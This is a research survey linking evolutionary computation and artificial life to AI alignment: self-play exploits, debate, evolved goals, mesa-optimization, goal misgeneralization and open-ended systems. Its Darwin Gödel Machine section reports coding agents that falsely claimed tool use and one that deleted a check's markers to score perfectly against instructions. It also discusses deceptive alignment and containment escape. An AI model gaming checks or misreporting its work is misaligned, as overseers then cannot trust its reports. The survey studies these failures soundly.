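A program that learns by playing against itself is coevolving with a population of one. *The challenge of accurate evaluation* calls self-play a special case of coevolution, a connection researchers noticed early. In the 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon became a very strong backgammon player through self-play and reinforcement learning. In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair reproduced part of its success with a simple hill climber that randomly changed a neural network and played the new version against the old. They concluded that the coevolutionary set-up and the nature of backgammon had contributed more to TD-Gammon's success than the learning method had.

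A program trained by self-play can still have large weaknesses. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned by self-play. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Human amateurs could beat the new program, and KataGo easily beats amateurs, so the three form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. KataGo's self-play games had apparently not included the positions that the new program steered it into.

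In adversarial training, a network learns from inputs designed to make it fail. Similarly, in a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Blair (2018), in *Coevolution*, teaches this pairing of "artist" and "critic" as an example of coevolution. In 2017, Ashish Shrivastava and colleagues at Apple noticed that the judging network focused on the latest images, so old faults it no longer detected could return. They stored earlier images and trained the judging network on those too. This is the same method as coevolution's hall of fame, and they seem to have arrived at it independently.

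### Digital Red Queen

The study that most clearly builds on coevolution research is *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model writes competing programs. The programs, called warriors, play Core War, a game from 1984 in which they share one computer memory and try to make each other crash. GPT-4.1 mini mutated the warriors, and MAP-Elites kept a varied set of them. At every moment, the surviving warriors split a fixed reward, so a warrior gained by staying alive and by eliminating others.

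Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Of the human-written warriors, 96% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 28% of them on average. Each had specialised in beating the opponent it was trained on.

They then ran the process in rounds, with each new warrior evolving against earlier winners. To measure progress, they tested the winners against 317 human warriors instead of relying on the evolving scores. The warriors became more general over the rounds. Across 96 separate runs, the warriors' behaviour also became more alike, though their code did not. The trend was weak, and full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

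Kumar and colleagues also counted cycles, meaning sets of three warriors in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. They found 77% fewer cycles when new warriors had to face winners from up to ten previous rounds instead of only the latest one. They cite Hillis, Rosin and Belew, Cliff and Miller, Ficici and Pollack, and Watson and Pollack, so the hall of fame and the diagnosis of cycling both count as ideas taken from earlier work.

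Warriors still exploited edge cases in the simulator, such as numbers that grew astronomically large, even though their opponents coevolved with them. Kumar and colleagues had to add code to handle these cases.

Mickel Liu and co-authors applied self-play to safety training in 2025. One language model alternated between writing attacks and answering them. It found more varied attacks than a model trained against a fixed defender, and it became harder to attack than a model trained against a fixed attacker. Their solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, and they proved that if training reaches one, the defender gives safe answers to every attack. The proof doesn't show that training will reach one, and an answer counts as safe if the scoring model rates it as safe.

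### AI safety via debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. The winner is the system the judge decides gave the more truthful and useful information, so each has a reason to point out the other's errors. This is meant to let people supervise answers they couldn't check alone. The debaters test each other, much as Hillis's parasites tested his sorting networks.

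Their solution concept is optimal play by both sides. They argue, by analogy with complexity theory, that a judge with limited time could settle far harder questions by watching an optimal debate than by checking one system's answer. This depends on an assumption about people, that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

In a small experiment, two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed by taking turns revealing pixels to a classifier that saw only those pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59% to 89%. The programs planned their moves by searching ahead and did not learn from earlier debates, so the experiment doesn't test whether training would reach optimal play.

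Training debaters could fail in the ways Watson and Pollack's populations did. Debaters might cycle through rhetorical tricks, each beating the last without bringing the judge closer to the truth. Win rates wouldn't show this, since two copies of the same system each win half their debates however honest they are. Developers could watch for it by saving old debaters as opponents and measuring the judge's accuracy on questions with known answers.

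Irving and his co-authors present debate as an extension of self-play in games such as Go, not of coevolution. Any influence from Hillis or from Ficici and Pollack was probably indirect. Debate avoids one of the older problems by design, because one side's win is the other's loss, so the two can't both raise their scores by going easy on each other. They could still both do badly at finding the truth, because they are trained only to win the judge's verdict.

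## Evolved learners whose goals differ from fitness

In most of the experiments described so far, evolution produced a behaviour directly. It can also produce an agent that learns. Selection still determines which agents leave offspring, but each agent also adjusts its behaviour during its life according to some internal sign of success. An agent usually has no access to its fitness, so what it learns to pursue can differ from what selection rewards.

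### How learning can guide evolution

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Hinton and Nowlan simulated the Baldwin effect, an idea from 1896 that learning can steer evolution even though parents don't pass on what they have learned.

In Hinton and Nowlan's model, a neural network has 20 possible connections, and only one pattern of connections is useful. Each connection has a gene that makes it present (1), makes it absent (0) or leaves it to learning (?). During its life, an organism tries random settings for the connections marked "?". If it finds the useful pattern, it keeps those settings, and the sooner it finds them, the more offspring it has.

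Without learning, only one genotype in 1,048,576 works and all the others score the same, so selection can't favor genotypes that are closer to the working one. Learning creates a slope of rising scores around that genotype. The table shows the average score of an organism whose fixed genes are all correct. As in the original simulation, organisms get 1,000 tries, and scores run from 1 for never finding the pattern to 20 for being born with it.

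| Genes left to learning | Chance of finding the pattern | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | Born with it | 20 |

Learning lets evolution fix the correct genes a few at a time, because it gives value to a partial set of the right genes, which would otherwise be useless (Houghton 2024, *Cooperation as well as learning*). Evolution without learning never solved the problem. The advantage of fixing another gene shrinks once most are correct, and Hinton and Nowlan saw very little selection for fixing the last few.

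The effect matters only on landscapes that are hard to search without learning, and only if the organism can recognise the right pattern when it finds it. Hinton and Nowlan built their organisms to recognise exactly the pattern that selection rewarded, so the organisms' goal couldn't differ from fitness. In a footnote, they suggest that some traits that are now genetically fixed may once have been goals that an organism's ancestors had to reach by learning.

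### Ackley and Littman's inherited goals

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman let evolution choose the goal as well. They used the grid world of plants, predators and hiding places described at the start, which has no fitness function. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt this world and describe how its agents work. Each agent has two small neural networks:

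- The **evaluation network** turns what the agent perceives into a single number that represents how good the situation is. The agent inherits this network, and it never changes during the agent's life.
- The **action network** turns the same perceptions into a move. The agent inherits its starting weights, but learning changes them.

After each move, the agent compares its new evaluation with the previous one. If the evaluation rose, learning makes that move more likely in similar situations, and if it fell, less likely. An agent whose evaluation network rates nearby plants highly will learn to approach plants, and one whose network rates walls highly will learn to walk into walls, which injures it. The learning rule works equally well in both cases, and only selection can remove the harmful goal.

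Ackley and Littman compared five kinds of population and found that those with both evolution and learning did best. Learning alone did better than evolution alone. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo point out that the original paper has no statistical tests and doesn't give the learning rates, so they had to choose some settings themselves. They ran 4,000 trials for each kind of population and stopped a trial if the population was still alive after 2,000 steps.

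| Population | Average survival in steps | Still alive at 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 12% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 9% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3% |
| Random walk | 864 | 3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2% |

The first two and the last rank in the same order as in the original, but adding evolution to learning gained only 61 steps, and evolution alone did worse than walking at random. Replacing the neural networks with short lists of rules added 202 steps, so the design of the agents mattered more than whether they evolved. The learning-only agents inherited nothing, so selection presumably hadn't shaped their goals, and it is unclear why learning from those goals helped.

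These trials were also very short. According to *Out of Control*, successful agents in Ackley and Littman's world lived for 25,000 steps, more than ten times as long as a whole trial in the rebuilt version. The new results are therefore weak evidence about how goals evolve.

### Goals that selection stopped maintaining

Ackley and Littman kept one successful population running far beyond their original time limit and compared how fast its different genes changed. Selection tends to remove mutations in genes that affect fitness, so those genes change slowly.

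At first, the genes for evaluating plants changed slowly, because agents had to learn to approach food and would have learned something else without the right goal. Later, agents approached plants from birth, so the genes for this behaviour became stable. The genes for evaluating plants were no longer needed and began to change more freely. This is the Baldwin effect, and it fits Hinton and Nowlan's suggestion that a goal can turn into an inborn behaviour.

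Ackley and Littman also described a "shielding" effect, in which well-adapted inborn behaviour protects a bad goal from selection. Suppose agents flee from predators so reliably at birth that learning hardly changes this behaviour. A mutation that makes the evaluation network rate predators as good then barely reduces fitness, so it can spread by chance. Most agents still behave well, but one that lived unusually long might gradually learn to approach predators.

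Unlike the traits that spread without being part of the fitness function, a shielded goal can spread without any advantage of its own, because selection no longer maintains the old goal. An observer who watched the agents flee would probably conclude, wrongly, that they disliked predators.

### When the best reward is not fitness

A goal can also differ from fitness because the difference is useful. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define an optimal reward function as the one that gives a particular learner the highest average fitness across a set of environments. They searched for such functions by testing thousands of candidates, not by evolving them.

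In their first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry, and eating removed hunger for a single step. Water did not contribute to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and this was the best:

| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Best reward |
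|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry most of the time, so the difference between the first two rows mattered most. It amounts to a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, but the penalty had to be about the right size. Some reward functions made avoiding thirst so attractive that agents didn't eat often enough.

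In the second experiment, food was inside closed boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat the food before it escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening a box rewarding in itself. Agents that learned from it spent the first half of their lives opening boxes for no benefit, and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn how the boxes worked.

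With unlimited experience, the learning method in these experiments would in principle find the best behaviour for any reward, so a reward equal to fitness would be enough. Real agents have limited time and ability. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed internal rewards can make up for such limits.

Evolution may also be unable to give an animal the goal that would best serve its fitness. *Reward Is Not Enough* uses the example of a young bird that has to practise singing. If the bird found only improvement rewarding, a slow learner would lose interest, even if it badly needed the practice. A desire to sing well would work better, but genes would need some way to pick out the concept of singing well in the bird's brain. Evolution may be limited to a simpler reward that usually leads to good singing.

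Such a substitute works only while the relevant part of the environment stays the same. If thirst no longer prevented eating, Singh and colleagues' agent would still go to the water to avoid the penalty for thirst, and each trip would leave it less time to eat.

### Networks that alternated instead of learning

Evolution can also produce agents that appear to learn but don't. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn during their lifetimes which food was poisonous. Some got high scores without telling the foods apart, by eating every other item, because the experiment happened to alternate edible and poisonous food.

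If the same food had come in random order, alternating would have been right only about half the time. The networks scored well and seemed to have learned to avoid poison, but they had no such goal and had learned nothing about the food.

### Inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gave alignment researchers terms for the two-level case. The process that trains a system is the *base optimizer*, and the criterion it applies is the *base objective*. If a trained system itself searches for plans or actions that do well by a criterion represented inside it, the system is a *mesa-optimizer* and that criterion is its *mesa-objective*.

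This lets them separate two problems. *Outer alignment* means making the base objective match what the designer wants, which Sims failed to do when he rewarded speed and got creatures that fell over. *Inner alignment* means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, and either goal would earn the same training score. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that learned to look for red things will skilfully reach those objects instead of the doors.

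"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by its internal process rather than by what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so. The alternating networks follow a fixed routine, so they have no mesa-objective either.

Ackley and Littman's agents are a closer match, because they have an internal measure of success and a learning rule that adjusts their behaviour to increase it. But Ackley and Littman supplied the learning rule and the evaluation network, and evolution set only the weights. Their experiment is evidence that an evolved goal can differ from fitness, but not that evolution or training will produce an optimizer nobody planned, which is the other possibility that concerns Hubinger and colleagues.

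Hubinger and colleagues also describe *deceptive alignment*, in which a system understands the base objective and pursues it during training only so that training won't change its own goal. Ackley and Littman's agents couldn't do this, because they had no model of selection. But shielding can hide a bad goal behind good behaviour without any planning, so good behaviour in training would be weak evidence of a good goal even in a system that can't deceive. Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis speculative, and it includes no experiments.

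"Risks from Learned Optimization" has 35 references, but none is to Hinton and Nowlan, Ackley and Littman, Singh and colleagues, or Ellefsen's group. It does mention that an earlier term for mesa-optimizers, "optimization daemons", came out of discussions of humans and evolution. Biological evolution therefore influenced the idea, but judging by the citations, Hubinger and colleagues rediscovered what the earlier experiments had shown about goals and fitness.

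### Goal misgeneralization

Later experiments with modern neural networks showed *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and co-authors trained agents on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles. The agents made this mistake less often when a small share of the training levels had the coin elsewhere.

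The coin's fixed position resembles the alternating food, since in both cases a pattern in training made two different strategies score the same. Without that pattern, the networks that learned to alternate would have had to guess, whereas the CoinRun agents still played skilfully but pursued the wrong goal. Researchers can observe such behaviour without settling whether the agent searches over plans internally, which makes goal misgeneralization easier to test for than a mesa-objective.

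### Three levels of objective

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) adds the designer's intention as a separate level. The last column of the table applies this distinction to Ackley and Littman's world.

| Level | Meaning | Biological evolution | Ackley and Littman's world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | What the experimenter hopes to get, including safety | Beneficial general intelligence, as a thought experiment | Populations that adapt and survive |
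| Explicit incentives | The pressure that actually drives the search | Survival and reproduction | The rules for eating, dying and reproducing |
| Agent incentives | What the resulting agents pursue | Hunger, sexual desire and so on | Whatever raises the evaluation network's output |

A gap between the first two levels is a specification problem, such as a badly chosen fitness function. A gap between the last two is a robustness problem, because agent incentives that worked in one environment can fail in another. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example that more people in rich countries die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

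In most machine learning, designers directly reward what they want. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an artificial world, the incentive may be only a guess about which conditions will lead to something interesting, so the system is harder to control.

Ecoffet and colleagues adapted these categories from AI safety work, including work by Hubinger and colleagues. They cite plenty of artificial life research but not Ackley and Littman's experiment, although it has all three levels.

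### What the human example proves

Hubinger and colleagues use humans to illustrate inner misalignment. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people pursue other aims, and some choose not to have children. Similarly, a developer might train a system on one objective and find that it competently pursues another. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and don't expect it to withstand intense scrutiny.

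Ecoffet and colleagues see the same gap as largely good. Love, justice, creativity and intellectual life would look like waste to a society that cared only about reproducing. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth exists because people went beyond what evolution selected for, and that designers may sometimes want agents that can do the same.

Their conclusion depends on the ideal objective they chose for evolution in the thought experiment. If the objective was beneficial intelligence, people came closer to it by caring about more than reproduction, but if it was copying genes, contraception is a failure. People approve of the difference between their goals and fitness because they judge it by the values they ended up with. An AI developer would be in evolution's position, and might not share the values the new system ended up with.

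Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that a very capable system could pursue a trivial goal, but they suggest that if there are objective moral truths, capable agents may be more likely to converge on them. That convergence would give the drift of goals a direction. Nothing gave it a direction in Ackley and Littman's simulated world, where mutation could change a goal into anything once selection stopped maintaining it.

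*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes the premise that humans are misaligned with evolution. It argues that evolution didn't optimise people for fitness itself. Evolution selected traits that helped them survive and reproduce, and fitness measures how strong that selection was. On this view, people haven't departed from what evolution selected for, and their history may even be weak evidence that AI systems would keep pursuing human values as they became more capable. The correction to the usual wording is fair, but a developer also selects systems for what they do in training, and would still have to worry about what those systems will do elsewhere.

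*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that humans are enormously successful by the number of copies of their genes. This is a good reply to the claim that a gap between goals and fitness must end in disaster. Singh and colleagues' agents also had higher fitness because their reward differed from fitness. However, today's population mostly reflects conditions before reliable contraception, which is only a few generations old, so it is too early to tell how well human desires will serve reproduction from now on.

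The comparison also fits some AI systems better than others. People learn throughout their lives from rewards that evolution built into their brains. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so it has no close equivalent of this lifelong learning. A system that kept updating itself from a reward it computed internally would be much more like Ackley and Littman's agents.

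## Open-ended evolution and whether it can be steered

Ackley and Littman's grid world had no score, but its agents had a fixed set of things to do, such as eating and hiding. Other artificial life researchers wanted worlds with *open-endedness*, the capacity to keep producing new and significant things. An experimenter can't say in advance what such a world should produce, so it is hard to tell when the world has gone wrong.

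### Tierra

Thomas Ray, a tropical ecologist, built Tierra on a laptop. Tierra, described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991), is a block of computer memory in which short programs copy themselves. Ray wrote one program, the ancestor, which had 80 instructions and did nothing except reproduce. It found its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved that much free memory, and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The offspring then ran on its own simulated processor.

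The programs took turns using the processor. When the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, mainly the oldest ones and those that made the most errors. Bits flipped at random, both in memory and during copying. The system didn't score the programs, so a program was fit if it left copies before the reaper deleted it.

Programs in Tierra referred to places in memory by patterns of marker instructions instead of by number. To reach its copying code, a program searched in both directions for a matching pattern. It could write only to its own memory, but it could read and run its neighbours' code.

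This made parasites possible. In Ray's example, a single flipped bit turns the marker for the copying code into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant then measures its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lack the copying code. They can't reproduce alone, but when they search for copying code, they can find a neighbour's and run it to copy themselves. Copying 45 instructions takes less time than copying 80, so the parasites spread until hosts became scarce, then declined until the hosts recovered.

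Ray's runs went on to produce several more ways of living off neighbours:

| Program | Instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copying code |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | Runs its own code, and the 45-instruction parasites around it die out |
| New parasite | 51 | Gets past the host's resistance |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Takes over a parasite's processor and makes it copy the hyper-parasite |
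| Social program | 61 | Can reproduce only beside a similar program |
| Cheater | 27 | Sits between two social programs and takes over the processor as it passes from one to the other |

Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. The remaining programs were closely related, and some came to depend on similar neighbours, a dependence that cheaters could exploit.

Ray planned none of this, but his design allowed it. He let programs run one another's code, though not overwrite it, so a program could borrow a neighbour's copying code.

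### Keeping the programs inside a virtual computer

Ray first planned to let his programs run directly on the processor of an isolated computer, with metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. When he visited Los Alamos in 1989, Langton and Doyne Farmer suggested that he simulate an imaginary computer inside the real one. No other machine could execute the imaginary computer's language, so the programs wouldn't run if somebody copied them to another machine.

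Ray's 1991 paper gives three reasons for using a virtual computer. The most urgent was that evolving machine code might turn into viruses or worms, which would be difficult to eradicate because their code would keep changing. On a virtual computer, the programs are "nothing more than data on a real computer", and no more dangerous than a text file. A virtual computer can also be moved to new hardware when the old machine becomes obsolete. Finally, almost any mutation breaks ordinary machine code, whereas Ray could design a language for the virtual computer that tolerated mutation better. He remarked that the other two reasons might be moot, because ordinary machine code might be too brittle to evolve much at all.

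Ray writes in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that Tierra's programs "can not escape". The claim was reasonable for Tierra because its language had 32 simple instructions and none for communicating with the outside. It would be too strong as a general rule, because it holds only if the simulator has no fault that a program could exploit, and evolution has found many faults in simulators.

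The virtual computer contained the programs but didn't give Ray full control over them. In *How I created life in a virtual universe*, Ray (1993) recalls that he turned off mutation to stop evolution, but the programs evolved anyway. Parasites copied code inaccurately and moved pieces of it from one program to another, which was enough to create new genotypes. For experiments that needed a fixed set of programs, Ray had to add a rule that offspring must be identical to their parents.

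### Why Tierra stopped producing anything new

Ray's programs became shorter and faster, then stopped improving. The ancestor needed 839 processor steps to reproduce. Its best descendant had 22 instructions and needed 146 steps, so it was 5.75 times as efficient.

Ray (1995), in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, explains why evolution in Tierra didn't produce anything more complicated. A complex program takes longer to copy, so it can't beat a very short one that copies itself quickly. Apart from dealing with its neighbours, a program had nothing to do for which extra code would make up for the slower copying.

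As a remedy, Ray proposed a larger and more varied world, spread over thousands of computers whose owners would donate spare processor time. The supply of time would rise and fall as people worked and slept, so programs that could sense these changes and move between computers would have an advantage. He hoped to start a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the period more than 500 million years ago when most major groups of animals appeared.

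This plan loosened the containment because programs would now travel between real computers, though they would always stay inside copies of the virtual one. Ray (1995) promised hard limits on how much each organism could send and reported that Sun Microsystems had hired an outside expert to review the project's security. The networked version ran in the late 1990s but did not produce the explosion he hoped for.

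### Measuring open-endedness

Tierra also shows why it is hard to tell whether evolution in an artificial world is still producing innovations. Counting new genotypes doesn't work, because mutation can always produce more. Tierra has 32 instructions, so there are 32^80, or about 10^120, possible programs of 80 instructions. Measuring genome length doesn't work either. When Ray made Tierra favour long programs, one run produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions, but their length doesn't prove that they did anything more complicated.

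In the 1990s, Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and their co-workers proposed *evolutionary activity statistics* to separate useful novelty from noise. Each genotype has a counter that goes up by one each time step it exists. The researchers also run a "shadow" population with the same births, deaths and mutations, but with survivors chosen at random. If no genotype in the shadow population lasts more than 60 steps, one that reaches 500 in the real population has probably lasted because of selection. Evolution counts as unbounded if new genotypes keep passing the threshold set by the shadow population and the total activity or diversity keeps growing.

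Bedau, Snyder and Packard reported in 1998 that the fossil record passed this test but the artificial worlds they examined did not. Three years later, Alastair Channon reported that his own world, Geb, passed it. Geb produces far less novelty than the biosphere, so passing the test doesn't show that a world has the open-ended evolution researchers were looking for.

The MODES toolbox, which Emily Dolson, Anya Vostinar, Michael Wiser and Charles Ofria published in 2019, uses a different filter. It counts an organism only if it still has living descendants after a chosen length of time, which removes mutants that soon die out. It then measures four things about the remaining organisms: how much the population is changing, how much of it has never appeared before, how complex its most complex member is, and how many kinds coexist. A world can score high on one measure and low on another. The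 user still has to choose the length of time and a measure of complexity.

Other researchers asked what a world needs in order to be open-ended. Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four necessary conditions in 2014:

- Individuals must meet some non-trivial minimum requirement before they can reproduce.
- The evolution of new individuals must create new ways to meet that requirement.
- Individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world.
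- The way the world represents individuals must not limit how complex they can become.

These ideas were tested in Chromaria, a world of coloured creatures that can reproduce only where the surroundings match their own colours. A creature that succeeds becomes part of the surroundings, so others can match its colours. Tierra arguably fails the first condition, because its only requirement was to make a copy, which a program of 22 instructions could do.

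### Novel and learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines open-endedness in terms of an observer instead of an evolving population. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as organisms, programs or research papers. The observer studies those produced so far and predicts later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting artifact *T* after seeing the first *t* artifacts, and let E denote the expected value.

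The system is *novel* if, however much the observer has seen, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict:

for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

It is *learnable* if seeing more of the series always makes a later artifact easier to predict:

for every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

A system is open-ended for that observer if it is both. In the simplest made-up example, the error equals the number of steps the observer has to look ahead:

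| Artifacts seen | Error on artifact 4 | Error on artifact 5 | Error on artifact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A system is novel if an observer's prediction errors are larger for later outputs, and learnable if the errors shrink as the observer sees more of the earlier outputs. A television showing random noise isn't novel in this sense, because once the observer has learned what kind of noise to expect, later pictures are no harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't learnable, because seeing earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

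Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended for expert players, who found its moves surprising and could learn from them. An oracle that already knew perfect play would never find them surprising, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn more from them.

Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the time span considered. AdA, an agent that learned from billions of possible tasks in a simulated world, began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues therefore call it open-ended only over that period.

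Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argued in 2023 that attempts to quantify open-endedness are misguided, because an open-ended system will eventually behave in ways that no model of it covers, and so no measure based on that model will either. They recommended studying the mechanisms instead. Hughes and colleagues reply that the definition becomes objective once someone specifies the observer, and that experimenters could then measure how well people or language models predict the system. This makes the definition usable, but two laboratories with different observers could still disagree about the same system.

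The formula for novelty is also looser than its verbal definition. If the error on later artifacts rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 and never reaches 1, the novelty condition holds even though the extra surprise soon becomes negligible. The learnability condition, however, is very strict, since a single artifact that fails to improve a prediction breaks it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a weaker version in which such failures only have to be unlikely.

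An open-ended system also doesn't have to explore everything. Hughes and colleagues point out that programs like AlphaGo met their definition of open-endedness but still missed a weakness simple enough for amateurs to exploit, as KataGo did.

### POET

One way to keep a world from running out of challenges is to let it generate new ones. In 2019 Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced POET, which creates obstacle courses and trains two-legged simulated robots to cross them. A few numbers describe each course, such as the width of its gaps and the height of its stumps. POET repeats three operations:

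1. It mutates some of the courses that robots can already handle. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current robots, and gives priority to courses unlike earlier ones.
2. It trains each robot on its own course.
3. From time to time it tries robots on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

Keeping difficulty in the middle range has the same purpose as lowering a parasite's virulence in coevolution.

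Moving robots between courses proved valuable. In one run, a robot on nearly flat ground had learned to shuffle along on one knee, and more training there didn't get it to stand up. Its descendant on a course with stumps had to stand to get over them. When POET moved the descendant back to the flat course, the descendant beat the kneeling robot. POET also solved courses that were too hard for direct training.

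POET describes each course with a short list of numbers, which limits what it can produce. Hughes and colleagues expect it to stop producing anything new once its robots can cross every course those numbers allow. A 2020 version describes the ground with a more flexible function, which allows more varied courses but still produces only ground to walk on.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu, Robert Lange and Jeff Clune, applies a similar approach to programs that write software. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for a real coding agent, so Zhang and her co-authors used tests instead.

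The system keeps an archive of coding agents, each a program built around the same language model. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines a record of its own failures, proposes a change to its code and writes a modified version. The new agent takes a set of programming tests and joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

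After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the test problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are low by current standards. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from changes to the code around it, such as better tools for editing files and a way to compare several attempted solutions. Versions without the archive, or without self-modifying agents, did worse.

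In another experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix a fault in the agents, which sometimes reported using a tool, such as a test program, when they hadn't. An automatic check detected false reports by looking for markers that real tool use left in the record. One of the resulting agents got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to change them. This disabled the check without fixing the fault.

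GenProg's php patches could interfere with their own tests in much the same way. Keeping the record outside the code that agents can edit would be safer. The researchers discovered the trick because the archive stores every change along each line of descent. They also ran the agents in a sandbox with time limits, a modern counterpart of Ray's virtual computer. The sandbox limits what agents can affect, but it couldn't have prevented this cheat, which happened entirely inside it.

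Clune had also worked on POET and MAP-Elites, so the use of an archive of varied stepping stones counts as inherited from evolutionary computation.

### Creativity against control

Ecoffet and colleagues think creativity and control may be fundamentally at odds in open-ended systems. They compare two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. One lets scientists study whatever they like and publish everything. The other has a central agency that assigns their work and restricts what they share. The second society would probably discover much less, but the first might also discover and publish new kinds of weapons. The designer of an open-ended system faces a similar choice because, like the regulator of an economy, they set incentives but don't choose the products.

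Biology gives reasons for both optimism and pessimism about steering open-ended evolution. People bred dogs from wolves, so a product of open-ended evolution can later become very responsive to human wishes. But attempts to adjust whole ecosystems have often gone badly. Australians released cane toads to control a pest, but the toads did great damage and didn't reduce the pest's numbers. "Killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production.

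In 1995, Ray argued that nobody could breed algae into maize, because a person who knew only algae couldn't imagine maize, and wouldn't know how to breed it from algae even with a full description. He therefore proposed letting digital organisms evolve freely, looking for useful ones, and breeding those in captivity. Customers would receive versions that couldn't reproduce or mutate.

This sensibly keeps open-ended evolution away from the people who use its products. Ray also thought that nobody would need to check the evolved code as long as its performance was easy to verify, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score is a good reason to check the code anyway.

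Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that approving an open-ended system once is not enough, because its later products may differ from those that people examined. They write *R*ₜ(*A*) for the harm that an observer at time *t* expects from a product *A*, and call the product acceptable if this is at most ε. Approval fails if, for some *t* < *t*′ < *t*\*,

*R*ₜ(*A*ₜ′) ≤ ε and *R*ₜ(*A*ₜ\*) > ε

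so that an earlier product is acceptable and a later one is not.

The conclusion is right, but the formula misses the worst case, in which the observer expects the later product to be safe and learns otherwise only after the system has made it. Both estimates come from the observer at time *t*, so the formula describes a danger that this observer already expects.

Sheth and colleagues also correctly derive from the novelty condition that some future product will always be harder to predict. But an unpredictable product isn't necessarily dangerous. POET's courses, for example, may be surprising, but they are all simulated terrain. How much harm a surprising product can do depends on what the system can make and what it can access. Sheth and colleagues accept that novelty and learnability alone don't imply misalignment.

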